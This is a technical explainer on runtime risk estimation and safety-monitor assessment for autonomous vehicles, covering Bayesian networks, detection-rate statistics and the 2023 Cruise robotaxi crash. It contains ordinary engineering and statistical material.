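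The risk calculation takes 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that feed it lengthened each cycle of the driving software from 24 to 217 milliseconds. A car at 30 km/h travels 1.6 metres in the extra time. The researchers also averaged the estimate over its last 20 values. At 217 milliseconds per cycle, that average would cover more than four seconds, so the estimate would respond too slowly for emergency braking but fast enough for deciding whether to continue a trip.

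They also tried the method on a simulated underwater vehicle inspecting a pipeline, using probabilities from 350 scenarios. When one of its six thrusters lost power, the estimated likelihood of a collision rose to 25 percent. After the vehicle redistributed the work among its thrusters, the estimate fell to 15 percent. An operator could follow the effect of a response this way, but the researchers had not yet compared these estimates with actual collisions over many runs.

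### Searching for dangerous scenes

A car that rarely crashes rarely fails in random simulated scenes either, so estimating its barriers' failure rates takes a long time. In *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues (2022) used ReSonAte to look for dangerous scenes. They scored each simulated scene by adding its estimated collision rate to penalties for running red lights, ignoring stop signs and leaving the route. They counted a scene as high-risk if it scored above 0.65, a limit that 95 percent of earlier scenes had stayed under.

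They developed two ways of choosing the next scene. *Random neighbourhood search* picks scenes at random until one is high-risk, tries several similar ones, then moves on. *Guided Bayesian optimisation* fits a statistical model to all the scores so far and picks a scene where the predicted score is high or very uncertain. Both keep successive scenes plausible, for instance by limiting how much the rain can change from one to the next. Each method generated 250 scenes. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other two.

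| Method | High-risk scenes | Total time (minutes) | High-risk scenes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid | 56% | 309 | 27 |
| Random | 66% | 323 | 31 |
| Halton sequence, which spreads scenes evenly | 71% | 315 | 34 |
| Random neighbourhood search | 83% | 332 | 38 |
| Guided Bayesian optimisation | 92% | 897 | 15 |

Guided optimisation found the highest share of high-risk scenes but was the slowest. The neighbourhood search was the quickest, though only slightly ahead of the Halton sequence.

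These percentages don't confirm that ReSonAte's estimates are right, because the estimates are part of the score that the search is designed to raise. Few driving violations occurred, even in scenes with high scores. Ramakrishna and colleagues attribute this to a well-trained network and good emergency braking, but it could also mean that the estimates were too high.

They then retrained the driving network with 50 of the high-risk scenes added to its original data. The number of test scenes with a violation (including collisions) fell from 11 to 6 out of 80, though both versions still ran red lights. The test set included scenes in which the original network had failed before, which favours the retrained one. Searching for dangerous scenes is useful for finding weaknesses, but there is little evidence that it made this car safer.

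A search of this kind also distorts the averages, because it deliberately produces too many dangerous scenes. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by weighting each result by how common its scene is in reality compared with the simulation. Suppose engineers simulate the invented taxi with degraded sensors half the time, although this is true of only 2 percent of rainy miles. The plain average of the two injury rates would be 30 per million miles. Giving the runs with degraded sensors a weight of 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04, and the others a weight of 0.98 / 0.5 = 1.96, brings it back to

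0.5 × 0.04 × 55 + 0.5 × 1.96 × 5 = 6.0.

The weights are only as good as the 2 percent figure, which has to come from real operation.

### Bayesian networks

A *Bayesian network* can represent a fault that affects several barriers at once, which a bow-tie diagram cannot easily do because it follows straight lines from threat to consequence. The network joins uncertain quantities with arrows and gives each one a table of probabilities for every combination of values of the quantities that point to it. When sensors reveal the value of one quantity, the network updates the probabilities of the others. For the invented taxi, arrows would run from the state of the sensors to the alarm, the driving function and the fallback. Entering "alarm" in this network gives a rate of 18.4 injury crashes per million miles that accounts for the shared fault.

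*Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024) describes SINADRA, an early method of this kind. It uses a Bayesian network to estimate the risk of the current situation, because the danger from a failure depends on where it happens. A blocked camera, for example, is more dangerous outside a school than on an empty road.

Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, added a monitor for unfamiliar inputs to such a Bayesian network. They simulated a platoon, a line of automated vehicles following one with a human driver. Each follower uses a neural network to read speed-limit signs. The monitor compares the image's colours with those in the training data and produces a p-value for each of the red, green and blue channels. If any p-value is 0.01 or lower, it marks the sign reading as unreliable.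 The Bayesian network combines this mark with the vehicle's speed, the gap to the vehicle in front and the quality of the distance readings, and assigns the vehicle to one of six states. In the safest state, the vehicle drives as normal. In the last, the sign reader is considered unreliable and the vehicle switches to a simpler form of cruise control.

Because each sign has three chances to fall below the limit, up to 3 percent of familiar signs would be marked. The network should therefore include each alarm's false-alarm and miss rates along with the alarm itself. Treating every marked sign as a failure of the sign reader would be the same mistake as assigning the hypothetical taxi a rate of 55 at each alarm.

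Building the network by hand is laborious. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) derives it from the hazard analysis instead. The example is a car that parks itself while the driver walks away, and the method starts with a fault tree for hitting a pedestrian. Each event in the tree becomes a variable in the network, and each "and" or "or" becomes a table of probabilities. Experts fill in the first version of the tables, and simulation results can refine them. As the car drives, it feeds the weather, the road type and its own speed into the network, which calculates how much confidence to place in the object detector.

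That confidence is a judgement based on whether the detector's training data covered such conditions, how consistent its predictions are and how well engineers tested it. Converting it into an accident rate would need another step. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated the method in CARLA with changing weather but did not report how accurate it was.

They also had a program learn the limits of the operational design domain from simulated drives, and the result shows the danger of relying on such data. For the same light and fog, one learned rule puts speeds above 43.8 km/h outside the domain, while another puts speeds above 56.6 km/h inside it if rain stays below a limit. Driving faster should not bring a parking car back within its safe limits. The program probably had too few examples at those speeds.

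### CUBICS and evidence from real images

A network for a whole car needs hundreds of probabilities, and an error in one can spread to the rest. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, consider a complete network too fragile to build and maintain. Their method assesses one component at a time, such as a pedestrian detector. Like Popov's method, it divides the domain into conditions and keeps a separate estimate for each, but it counts the component's mistakes instead of accidents. The component can collect this evidence in *shadow mode*, where it runs in the car without influencing the driving.

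For each situation, such as a rainy night, CUBICS turns r successes and f failures into three numbers that add up to one:

belief = r / (r + f + 2)
disbelief = f / (r + f + 2)
uncertainty = 2 / (r + f + 2)

The expected success rate is the belief plus half the uncertainty. With no data, all the weight is on uncertainty, so the expected rate is 50 percent. With thousands of observations, the uncertainty almost disappears.

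The car's information about its situation may be uncertain. If the estimated probability of rain is 80 percent and the detector misses a pedestrian, CUBICS adds 0.8 of a failure to the rain count and 0.2 to the dry count. This is a sensible approximation, but it doesn't account for the miss itself being evidence of rain. If rain and dry weather are equally likely and the detector fails ten times as often in rain, there is a 91 percent chance that a miss happened in rain, but CUBICS still assigns half of it to each. If the estimated probability of rain were always 50 percent, the results for rain and dry weather would become identical, even though the detector fails far more often in rain.

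Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 cycles of operation in eight situations with known failure rates, and the estimates moved towards the true values. This test did not check the method of dividing up failures, because the situation was always known. In a second test, they ran an object detector on photographs from BDD100K, a large collection of images from real driving, and counted how many of the people in them it found.

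| Situation | People found | People missed | Expected detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The overall figure hides the poor result in fog. The foggy images contained only 22 people, so the 95 percent interval for the detection rate in fog runs from about 8 to 45 percent. It may be wider, since several of the 22 could have been in the same photograph. Even so, the data are good reason to keep the car out of such fog until someone has tested it further. Herd and colleagues combined the situations into one figure and again got 65.3 percent, but with 21 times the uncertainty of the simple total, because the combined figure also reflects the situations with little data.

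Even a small share of wrong labels can undo this advantage. When the researchers moved part of the clear-day evidence into other situations, the estimates for situations with little data became too optimistic. Based on the counts in the table, if 1 percent of the people seen on clear days were mislabeled "fog at dawn or dusk", the expected detection rate in that fog would rise from 25 to 51 percent.

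A detection rate also doesn't translate directly into an accident rate. A car gets many images of the same pedestrian, so missing them in one image seldom stops it from braking. CUBICS counts a missed person in the distance the same as one a few metres ahead. It also never discards old results, so a detector that has recently become worse could keep a favourable estimate for a long time.

### Which methods use real accidents

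Most of this work has never used a real accident record.

| Work | Data behind the model | Test | Real accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hartsell and colleagues | Simulated driving | Simulated collisions | None |
| Ramakrishna and colleagues | Simulated driving | Simulated violations | None |
| Arshadizadeh and colleagues | Images of road signs | Simulated platoon | None |
| Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance | Expert judgement and simulation | Demonstration in a simulator | None |
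| Herd and colleagues | Photographs from real driving | Invented failure rates, then real photographs | None |
| Denney and Pai | Invented counts | Worked example | None |

An exception is Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, who use crash records to correct a traffic simulator. The simulated human drivers occasionally fail to notice a vehicle near them, which leads to crashes of various types. The simulator then goes through the following steps:

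1. Estimate how much each kind of human error contributes to each type of crash.
2. Compare the simulated frequency of each type with the frequency in real records.
3. Multiply the probability of each error by a factor between 0.5 and 2, choosing the factors that bring the simulated frequencies as close as possible to the real ones.
4. Run the simulation again and repeat, because the effect of an error on crashes is only roughly proportional to its probability.

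For example, if failures to notice a merging car caused 10 crashes in simulation but the records imply 15, the factor for that error would be 1.5. An earlier version of the study, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), used Michigan crash records from 2016 to 2021.

The researchers then placed an automated car in this traffic, made other drivers' dangerous manoeuvres more frequent, and used importance sampling to estimate the true crash rate. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe had 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the rate of average human drivers. Autoware.Universe also failed 8 of 14 tests of basic driving skills.

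The Michigan records correct the left side of the bow-tie, which covers the threats that other drivers pose. An operator needs records from its own fleet to learn how often an automated car's own barriers fail, because the drivers in the Michigan records were human.

### Correcting the barriers with the fleet's record

The fleet's record is most useful for this when it includes every stage between hazard and injury. Suppose the taxi company's simulator is accurate except that the fallback fails twice as often in reality as in simulation. The table compares what the company would expect in half a million rainy miles with what its logs contain. In the last two rows, the logged figures are the 12 double failures and three injury crashes already on the fleet's record.

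| Stage | Expected from simulation | In the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Driving function fails | 108 | 108 |
| Fallback fails too | 6 | 12 |
| Someone is injured | 1.5 | 3 |

If the simulator were right, three or more injuries would still happen 19 percent of the time, so the injury count is not enough to reveal the error. Twelve or more double failures would happen only 2 percent of the time, so that count is stronger evidence. The company can also use the logs to locate the error, because the counts agree with the simulator up to the point where the fallback has to act. This requires the company to log every failure of the driving function, including those the fallback handled before anyone noticed.

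The company can then update the fallback's failure rate the way Denney and Pai updated the rate for a barrier on their runway. If it gives the simulator's estimate the weight of 36 trials with 2 failures, adding 12 failures in 108 real trials raises the estimate from 5.6 percent to 14/144, or 9.7 percent. The result depends heavily on the weight chosen. If the simulator had run 10,000 trials and the company counted them all in full, the estimate would stay at 5.6 percent. More simulated trials reduce the effect of chance but don't correct a mistake in the simulator.

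Denney and Pai separate this slow correction, made between missions, from the estimate of risk during a mission. In the taxi, an alarm changes the probability that the sensors are degraded, which changes the risk estimate within a second. The accident record changes the failure rates over weeks or months.

Matching the overall accident rate is a weak check on the estimated crash rate during an alarm. A model in which degraded sensors made no difference could also match the record's 6.0 crashes per million miles, but its estimate during an alarm would be 6.0 instead of 18.4. The three injury crashes are too few to show which estimate is right, because if 18.4 is correct, there is still an even chance that none of them happened during an alarm.

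Failures of the driving function provide a better test. In half a million rainy miles, about 670 of the 10,000 hazards would occur during an alarm. The driving function would fail at about 7 of these if failures were no more likely during alarms, and at about 14 if the model is right. If alarms made no difference, there would be less than a 2 percent chance of 14 or more failures. The company could therefore learn from one season's logs whether its alarms identify dangerous driving, long before it had enough injuries to tell.

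## Check which hazards the monitor caught, and whether in time

The estimate of 18.4 injury crashes per million miles during an alarm relied on the assumption that the invented taxi's monitor raised an alarm on 90 percent of the miles with degraded sensors and on 5 percent of the others. To measure these rates instead, the company has to go through its logs and work out, for each decision the monitor made, whether there really was a hazard.

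### Labelling the monitor's decisions

Each decision gets one of four labels.

| | Hazard | No hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Hit | False alarm |
| No alarm | Miss | Correct silence |

Salako and Muhammad's *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes a procedure for checking which hazards a monitor caught. The company logs every decision along with the software version, the inputs the monitor received and the operating condition. It sets a rule in advance for what counts as a hazard, without using the monitor's own score. It then labels the decisions by that rule and counts those from the condition it wants to assess. In the paper's invented example, 50,000 decisions in one condition include two false alarms and two misses.

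Under the rule, a situation should count as a hazard if it is dangerous, even if no collision follows. For the taxi, a hazard might be any situation in which the planned path would bring it within the minimum safe distance of someone. If the rule required a collision, the monitor would be marked correct for giving no warning when the taxi slid through a red light at an empty junction.

When the monitor raises no alert, the rest of the recording usually shows whether it should have. Farid and colleagues could compare each forecast with what other road users went on to do. Salako and Muhammad cite a US field trial of cars that exchange warnings by radio. The trial recorded video, and vehicle data ten times a second, so that analysts could identify missed alerts as well as false ones. But if someone else intervened, such as a supervisor who braked or a pedestrian who jumped clear, the absence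 of a crash doesn't show that the monitor was right to raise no alert.

The company also has to choose whether to count decisions or hazards. A monitor that runs ten times a second makes 30 decisions during a three-second hazard. If it stays silent for two seconds and then raises an alarm for the last second, counting decisions gives 20 misses and 10 hits, and counting hazards gives one late hit. Counting hazards is better for estimating a miss rate, because decisions a tenth of a second apart are hardly independent evidence. Salako and Muhammad treat every decision as independent in their statistics, which they describe as an approximation at best.

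Reviewing only the alarms can't reveal the hazards the monitor missed. Suppose a month's log contains 100 alarms and 100,000 stretches of driving without an alarm. Reviewers find that 60 of the alarms were for real hazards. They then check 1,000 of the silent stretches at random and find hazards in two. That implies about 200 missed hazards in the whole log, so the monitor caught only 60 of about 260, or 23 percent. Because the estimate of missed hazards is based on only two cases, its 95 percent interval is wide, from about 24 to 720. The company could find misses faster by looking where the taxi braked hard or a passenger complained, but it couldn't scale up the result in the same way, because those stretches aren't a random sample.

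### When the alarm changes what happens next

If the taxi brakes after an alarm and nobody gets hurt, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. The recording shows a taxi slowing down safely in both cases, so to label the alarm, the company has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking. Engineers can run the same scene in a simulator with the monitor off and then on, but they can't rerun a scene that happened on the road.

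Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, reconstructed the other version for Waymo test cars whose supervisors had taken over. In effect, the supervisor was the monitor and the takeover was the alarm. The cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix with supervisors in 2019. For each takeover, the researchers went through these steps:

1. Start a simulation from the car's position, speed and sensor data at the takeover, and let the driving software continue.
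2. Check whether the simulated car ever overlaps the recorded position of another road user.
3. If it does, replace that road user's recorded movements with a model of how a person would brake or swerve.
4. If the two still touch, estimate the severity from the impact speed and angle.

The third step is necessary because other people would have reacted to the simulated car. Suppose the software starts to slow for a pedestrian, but the supervisor sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross and drives on, so the driver behind doesn't have to brake. If the simulation just replayed that driver's movements, it would show a rear-end collision that a real driver would probably have avoided.

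The researchers used the software version that was on the car at the time. Newer software would have made the comparison misleadingly favorable, because Waymo had improved it using these same takeovers.

More than 99.9 percent of takeovers led to no simulated contact. Supervisors take over for many reasons unrelated to safety, so this doesn't mean that nearly all takeovers were false alarms. The researchers counted 18 actual contacts, including one during 65,000 miles without a supervisor, and 29 simulated ones. Two of the 29 were real contacts that would have been worse without the takeover. Five of the eight most severe contacts, in which an airbag deployed or would have, were simulated, so a record of actual contacts alone would have omitted most of the serious ones.

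However, the simulation gives each road user a single fixed response, and the label can depend on which response is used. Suppose a taxi and a car 20 metres behind it are both travelling at 15 metres per second, and both can brake at 6 metres per second squared. If the taxi brakes, the gap shrinks by 15 metres for every second the other driver takes to respond. A driver who responds in 1.2 seconds stops in time, but one who takes 1.5 seconds runs into the taxi. Real drivers' response times vary by more than that, so running the scene with many response times would be more accurate. If 60 percent of the runs ended in contact, the company could count the alarm as 0.6 of a hit and 0.4 of a false alarm.

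Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that such methods exist but chose the simpler one for transparency, and they call their results informative but not definitive. Waymo also warns that single simulations of crashes reconstructed from police reports may give variable results. The method, like disengagement counts, omits any danger the supervisor overlooked.

### Whether the alarm came early enough

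Suppose a taxi is heading for a stationary van at 15 metres per second (34 mph). Its brakes respond after half a second and then slow it at 6 metres per second squared. To stop, it needs

15 × 0.5 + 15² / (2 × 6) ≈ 26 metres,

which is 1.75 seconds of driving at that speed. The last column of the table shows what happens on a wet road that halves the braking.

| Lead time | Distance to the van | Dry road | Wet road |
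|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 s | 45 m | Stops with 19 m to spare | Just stops |
| 2.0 s | 30 m | Stops with 4 m to spare | Hits at 9.5 m/s |
| 1.5 s | 22.5 m | Hits at 6.7 m/s | Hits at 11.6 m/s |
| 1.0 s | 15 m | Hits at 11.6 m/s | Hits at 13.4 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 7.5 m | Hits at 15 m/s | Hits at 15 m/s |

An alarm that comes too late to prevent a crash still counts as a hit. If a monitor raises an alarm for 18 of 20 hazards, but five of those alarms come too late, it catches 90 percent of the hazards but only 65 percent in time. A company should report both figures, using a deadline for each hazard based on the speed and road surface.

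Late alarms can still be useful. Hitting the van at 6.7 metres per second instead of 15 reduces the energy of the impact by 80 percent. It therefore makes sense to record the expected impact speed as well as whether the alarm met the deadline. When the taxi stops in time, there is no moment of contact, so the lead time also has to come from a reconstruction.

### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco against the signal. The impact threw her in front of an empty Cruise robotaxi, which hit her, stopped, then moved off again with her underneath. A regulatory filing by Cruise (2024) contains two reports that the company commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined their timelines and challenged some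 of their conclusions.

| Seconds from contact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The software's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan are consistent with a collision, but it doesn't consider that the two might collide |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane; this is the last moment when braking could avoid her |
| −0.25 | The software orders braking and steering |
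| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 5.8 | A difference in wheel rotation makes the software order a stop |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet |

The software detected something in its path and braked, so a simple count would include this as a detected hazard. But it ordered braking about half a second after the deadline Exponent calculated. A system that waited until the woman was in its lane would have had no time to react. The better opportunity came 2.1 seconds earlier, when the Nissan hit her in full view of the robotaxi's cameras. Exponent suggests in its summary that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to that first impact, which is hard to reconcile with its own deadline. Koopman argues that the software should have treated events in the next lane as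 a warning, and Exponent's calculation supports this.

The collision detector also caught the hazard, in that it registered the impact, but it misclassified it as the woman striking the side of the car. Just before contact, the lidar sensors it relied on could pick up only her raised leg. The car therefore pulled over instead of making the emergency stop that a frontal collision would have triggered. It was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but the map mislabelled the edge of that lane. Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed. An assessor who labels a monitor like this one needs to check what kind of hazard it reported, because the car's response depends on the kind reported.

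A check for problems with the vehicle itself finally stopped the car, because the woman's body was resisting its motion and one wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. By then the robotaxi had been dragging her for about four seconds. Without that check, it might have continued for up to 100 feet. Her legs were visible to a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but didn't classify or track them. Exponent conceded that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without investigating. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it had started moving again a twentieth of a second after it first stopped. Koopman recommends that a car wait for remote assistance after a collision.

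Cruise's staff at first mislabelled the event as a minor collision. A 14-second video from the car showed the impact but ended before the dragging, and Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also omitted it. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that staff had meant to mislead regulators, though it didn't interview the regulators. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. To avoid such mistakes, reviewers should label an event from a recording that continues until the vehicle has finally stopped and everyone around it is accounted for.

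NHTSA examined 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise cars and pedestrians, five of which ended in a collision. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the car took avoiding action in all five but couldn't avoid the collision. A count of detected and missed hazards would still record all five as detected. Cruise identified the reports itself, so they may not include pedestrians its cars never detected.

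Cruise paused its driverless fleet on 26 October and recalled the software on 950 cars, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*. In a chronology filed with NHTSA, Cruise estimated that the collision detector could contribute to another collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over 5 million miles. One event in 5 million miles is compatible with a rate anywhere from about one per million miles to one per 200 million, so the record could not confirm or refute the estimate.

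Cruise also told NHTSA that, with the updated software, the car would have stayed where it was after hitting the woman. This is a reconstruction of a single event, so it doesn't show how an updated car would behave after other kinds of collision, or how often it would block traffic for no reason. Cruise had ceased operations by the time NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, so its fleet could provide no further evidence.

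### Estimating the hazards that nobody noticed

A second detector can help to estimate how many hazards are missing from the log. Suppose the taxi's monitor finds 80 hazards in a month, and a program that searches the lidar recordings overnight finds 50. Reviewers confirm that all of them are real, and 40 are on both lists. The program found 40 of the monitor's 80, which suggests that it finds half of all hazards. Since it found 50, there should be about

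80 × 50 / 40 = 100

hazards in total. The two detectors found 80 + 50 − 40 = 90 different hazards between them, so about 10 escaped both. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of an animal population by catching, marking and releasing some of the animals and then catching a second sample. With these counts, the typical error in the total is about 5, so the number that escaped could be close to zero or nearly 20.

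The calculation assumes that a hazard missed by one detector is no more likely to be missed by the other. Suppose there were another 40 hazards in thick fog, where neither detector works. The two lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 100, but 50 hazards would have been missed instead of 10. A third detector with the same weakness wouldn't help. The best second detector is one that fails for different reasons, such as a roadside camera. The stop-arm cameras on Austin's school buses acted as such a detector when they found Waymo violations.

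False alarms cause the opposite error, an overestimate. If 10 of the monitor's 80 detections were false and reviewers failed to remove them, the estimate would be 100 hazards when it should be 70 × 50 / 40, or about 88.

When nobody can check which detections are real, a *latent-class model* can estimate the error rates from how often several signals agree. Medical researchers developed it for diagnostic tests that have no perfect reference test. Two signals aren't enough on one set of data. Their alarms can combine in four ways, and the shares of the four add up to one, so they provide only three independent numbers for five unknowns: the share of time a hazard is present, and a miss rate and a false-alarm rate for each signal. Three signals give seven numbers for seven unknowns, provided that their errors are independent. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026) applies the model to a production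 lane-keeping system to estimate, second by second, whether the lane markings were perceivable. Extensions of the model allow for errors that occur together, but they need more data or further assumptions.

### How many hazards a test needs

It takes about 3 / p independent hazards without a miss to show that a monitor's miss rate is below p, just as it takes about 3 / p miles without a death to show a death rate below p.

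The table applies this to a monitor meant to detect failures of the taxi's driving function in rain. The invented fleet has 108 such failures in its 50 weeks of driving.

| Miss rate to rule out | Hazards needed with no misses | Hazards needed with one miss | Time to collect them with no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 13 weeks |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 2.7 years |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 27 years |

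The company updates its software every five weeks, and each version has only about 11 such failures in rain. Even if the monitor caught all 11, the result would only rule out a miss rate above 24 percent. Engineers can collect hazards faster by staging them on a test track or in simulation, but the miss rate then applies only to the hazards they thought to stage.

Published tests often contain too few hazards to compare monitors. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) examines driving models that put their reasoning into words before planning a path, and tests monitors that check whether the path matches the words. In one test, only nine of the 100 cases were unsafe, and the conventional safety monitors included for comparison flagged between zero and four of them. A monitor that flagged four could have a true detection rate anywhere from 14 to 79 percent, and one that flagged none could have a rate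 of up to 34 percent, so the test can't reliably rank these monitors. Even Cai and Koutsoukos's 92 rainy episodes without a miss would only rule out a miss rate above about 3 percent.

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) explains how using two detectors, either of which can raise the alarm, and testing them separately could reduce the number of hazards needed. If each misses 1 hazard in 100 and their misses are independent, both miss only 1 in 10,000. Demonstrating that rate by testing the pair together would take about 30,000 hazards, whereas 299 are enough to test each detector. But if a shared weakness makes both miss the same 1 hazard in 200, the pair's miss rate is at least 50 times higher than calculated. The paper found that neural networks doing the same visual task tended to make errors together, even after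 training intended to make them independent. Separate tests therefore can't replace a test of how often both detectors miss the same hazard.

### When the log doesn't give the type of failure

Some logs record that the monitor was wrong but not whether it missed a hazard or raised a false alarm. Salako and Muhammad show that conservative Bayesian inference isn't always cautious enough to deal with this, even though it searches for the prior that gives a claim the least support.

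Their claim concerns the probability that a decision is wrong in either way. The assessor starts with confidence a that this probability meets a strict engineering goal. The assessor also believes that it can't be lower than some tiny floor, because no monitor is perfect. After seeing the record, the lowest defensible confidence in the claim is

aG / (aG + (1 − a)B)

where G is the lowest probability of that record for any monitor that meets the goal, and B is the highest for any monitor that breaks the claim. Salako and Muhammad prove four theorems of this form, two for logs without failure types and two for logs with them. As long as there are no failures, all four give the same answer.

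In their example, the goal is about one wrong decision in 9 billion, and the assessor is 90 percent confident that the monitor meets it. After about 900 billion correct decisions, the monitor makes one mistake. The table shows how many more correct decisions the monitor must make to restore 95 percent confidence. The last column assumes 3,000 cars driving day and night, each making ten decisions a second.

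| What the assessor knows and believes | Further decisions needed | Time for 3,000 cars |
|---|---|---|
| The type of failure is unknown | About 10 billion | 4 days |
| The type is known, and neither type can be rarer than one in 10¹⁵ | About 10 trillion | 11 years |
| The type is known, and only the total has a floor | No number is enough | Never |

The differences depend on which monitors a sceptic can imagine. If the log doesn't give the failure's type, a monitor exactly at the goal is almost as likely to produce one failure as a monitor just bad enough to make the claim false, so the failure barely weakens the case for the claim. If the log shows that the failure was a miss, a sceptic can imagine a monitor that meets the goal but whose mistakes are nearly all false alarms, with misses as rare as the floor allows. That monitor would be about 100,000 times less likely to produce a miss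 than a bad monitor whose mistakes are all misses.

If only the total has a floor, the sceptic can go further and imagine a good monitor that never misses anything. Such a monitor could not have produced the record, so G and the confidence are both zero. More correct decisions can't raise the confidence, because they only multiply zero by another number.

The assessor with the less detailed log ends up more confident. To avoid this, Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the confidence for every possible combination of failure types and using the lowest. For two failures of unknown type, the assessor would try two misses, two false alarms, and one of each. It is better to record the type in the first place when reviewers can determine it.

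The permanent loss of confidence comes from the assessor's beliefs, not from anything the monitor did. Few engineers would accept that a camera-based monitor might never miss a hazard, so it seems reasonable to set a minimum probability of missing each type. Salako and Muhammad suggest basing this minimum on the best results from comparable detectors. Its exact value matters less than it might seem, since raising it a thousandfold would still leave several trillion decisions to make after the failure.

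Another problem in applying the theorems to a real fleet is that they assume every label is correct. The goal in the example is so strict that if even one label in a million were wrong, the wrong labels would far outnumber the monitor's real mistakes. Adding misses to false alarms can also make a useless monitor look accurate. If only one decision in 10,000 involves a hazard, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 99.99 percent of the time. Salako and Muhammad note that their method could be extended to the share of hazards caught. Until then, a claim about total errors needs a separate limit on the share of hazards missed.

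## Work out how much the monitor lowers accident risk

A monitor that detects 99 percent of hazards may still prevent few accidents. The driving function copes with most hazards by itself, so an alarm at one of those prevents nothing. What counts is how the monitor does when the driving function fails. *Coverage* is the probability that the monitor prevents an accident, given that the driving function would otherwise have had one. It gives

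accident rate with the monitor = accident rate without it × (1 − coverage)

Suppose a test contains 10,000 hazards, and the driving function would crash at 100 of them without a monitor. Two monitors each miss 100 hazards, a miss rate of 1 percent. The first monitor's misses are independent of the driving function's failures. Spray blinds the second monitor's sensor and also causes many of the driving function's failures.

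| | Unrelated misses | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards the monitor misses | 100 | 100 |
| Crashes without a monitor | 100 | 100 |
| Crashes the monitor fails to prevent | 1 | 40 |
| Coverage | 99% | 60% |

The second monitor lets through 40 times as many crashes as the first, and the miss rate gives no hint of it. (The table assumes that every alarm comes in time. A late alarm lowers coverage as much as a missing one.)

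An assessor therefore has to measure coverage on the driving function's own failures. In the taxi fleet's half a million rainy miles, the driving function failed at 108 hazards and the fallback dealt with 96 of them, or 89 percent (95 percent interval about 81 to 94 percent). A test set of 10,000 hazards chosen in some other way would give a narrower interval, but the estimate might not match the fallback's coverage of the driving function's failures.

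### Why coverage changes when the driver improves

A coverage figure applies only to one version of the driving function. An update might, for example, make the taxi brake earlier for objects it can see but do nothing about spray.

| Cause of the crash | Crashes without a monitor, before | Prevented | Crashes without a monitor, after | Prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late braking for a visible object | 80 | 76 | 20 | 19 |
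| Spray hides the object | 20 | 4 | 20 | 4 |
| All | 100 | 80 | 40 | 23 |

The driving function now fails 60 percent less often, but the monitor's coverage has dropped from 80 to 58 percent because the update removed failures that the monitor was good at catching. Crashes therefore fall only from 20 to 17. An assessor who reused the old coverage would have expected 8. If the update had also raised the failures in spray from 20 to 25, crashes would have risen from 20 to 21, even though the driving function would still have failed less often overall and the monitor was unchanged.

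In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) looked for this effect in the CARLA simulator. A neural network drove the car, while a separate monitor with no learned parts used lidar to track obstacles and braked hard if the car came too close to one. They tested five snapshots of the network from its training, each on 2,400 trips covering every combination of 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random variations.

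Each trip ran first without the monitor, until the car crashed or arrived. The researchers then repeated the recorded trip with the monitor on, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. Without this limit, an early false alarm might have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard, leaving no crash for the monitor to prevent. The table compares the second snapshot with the fifth, the safest without a monitor.

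| Traffic | Crashes per km, no monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

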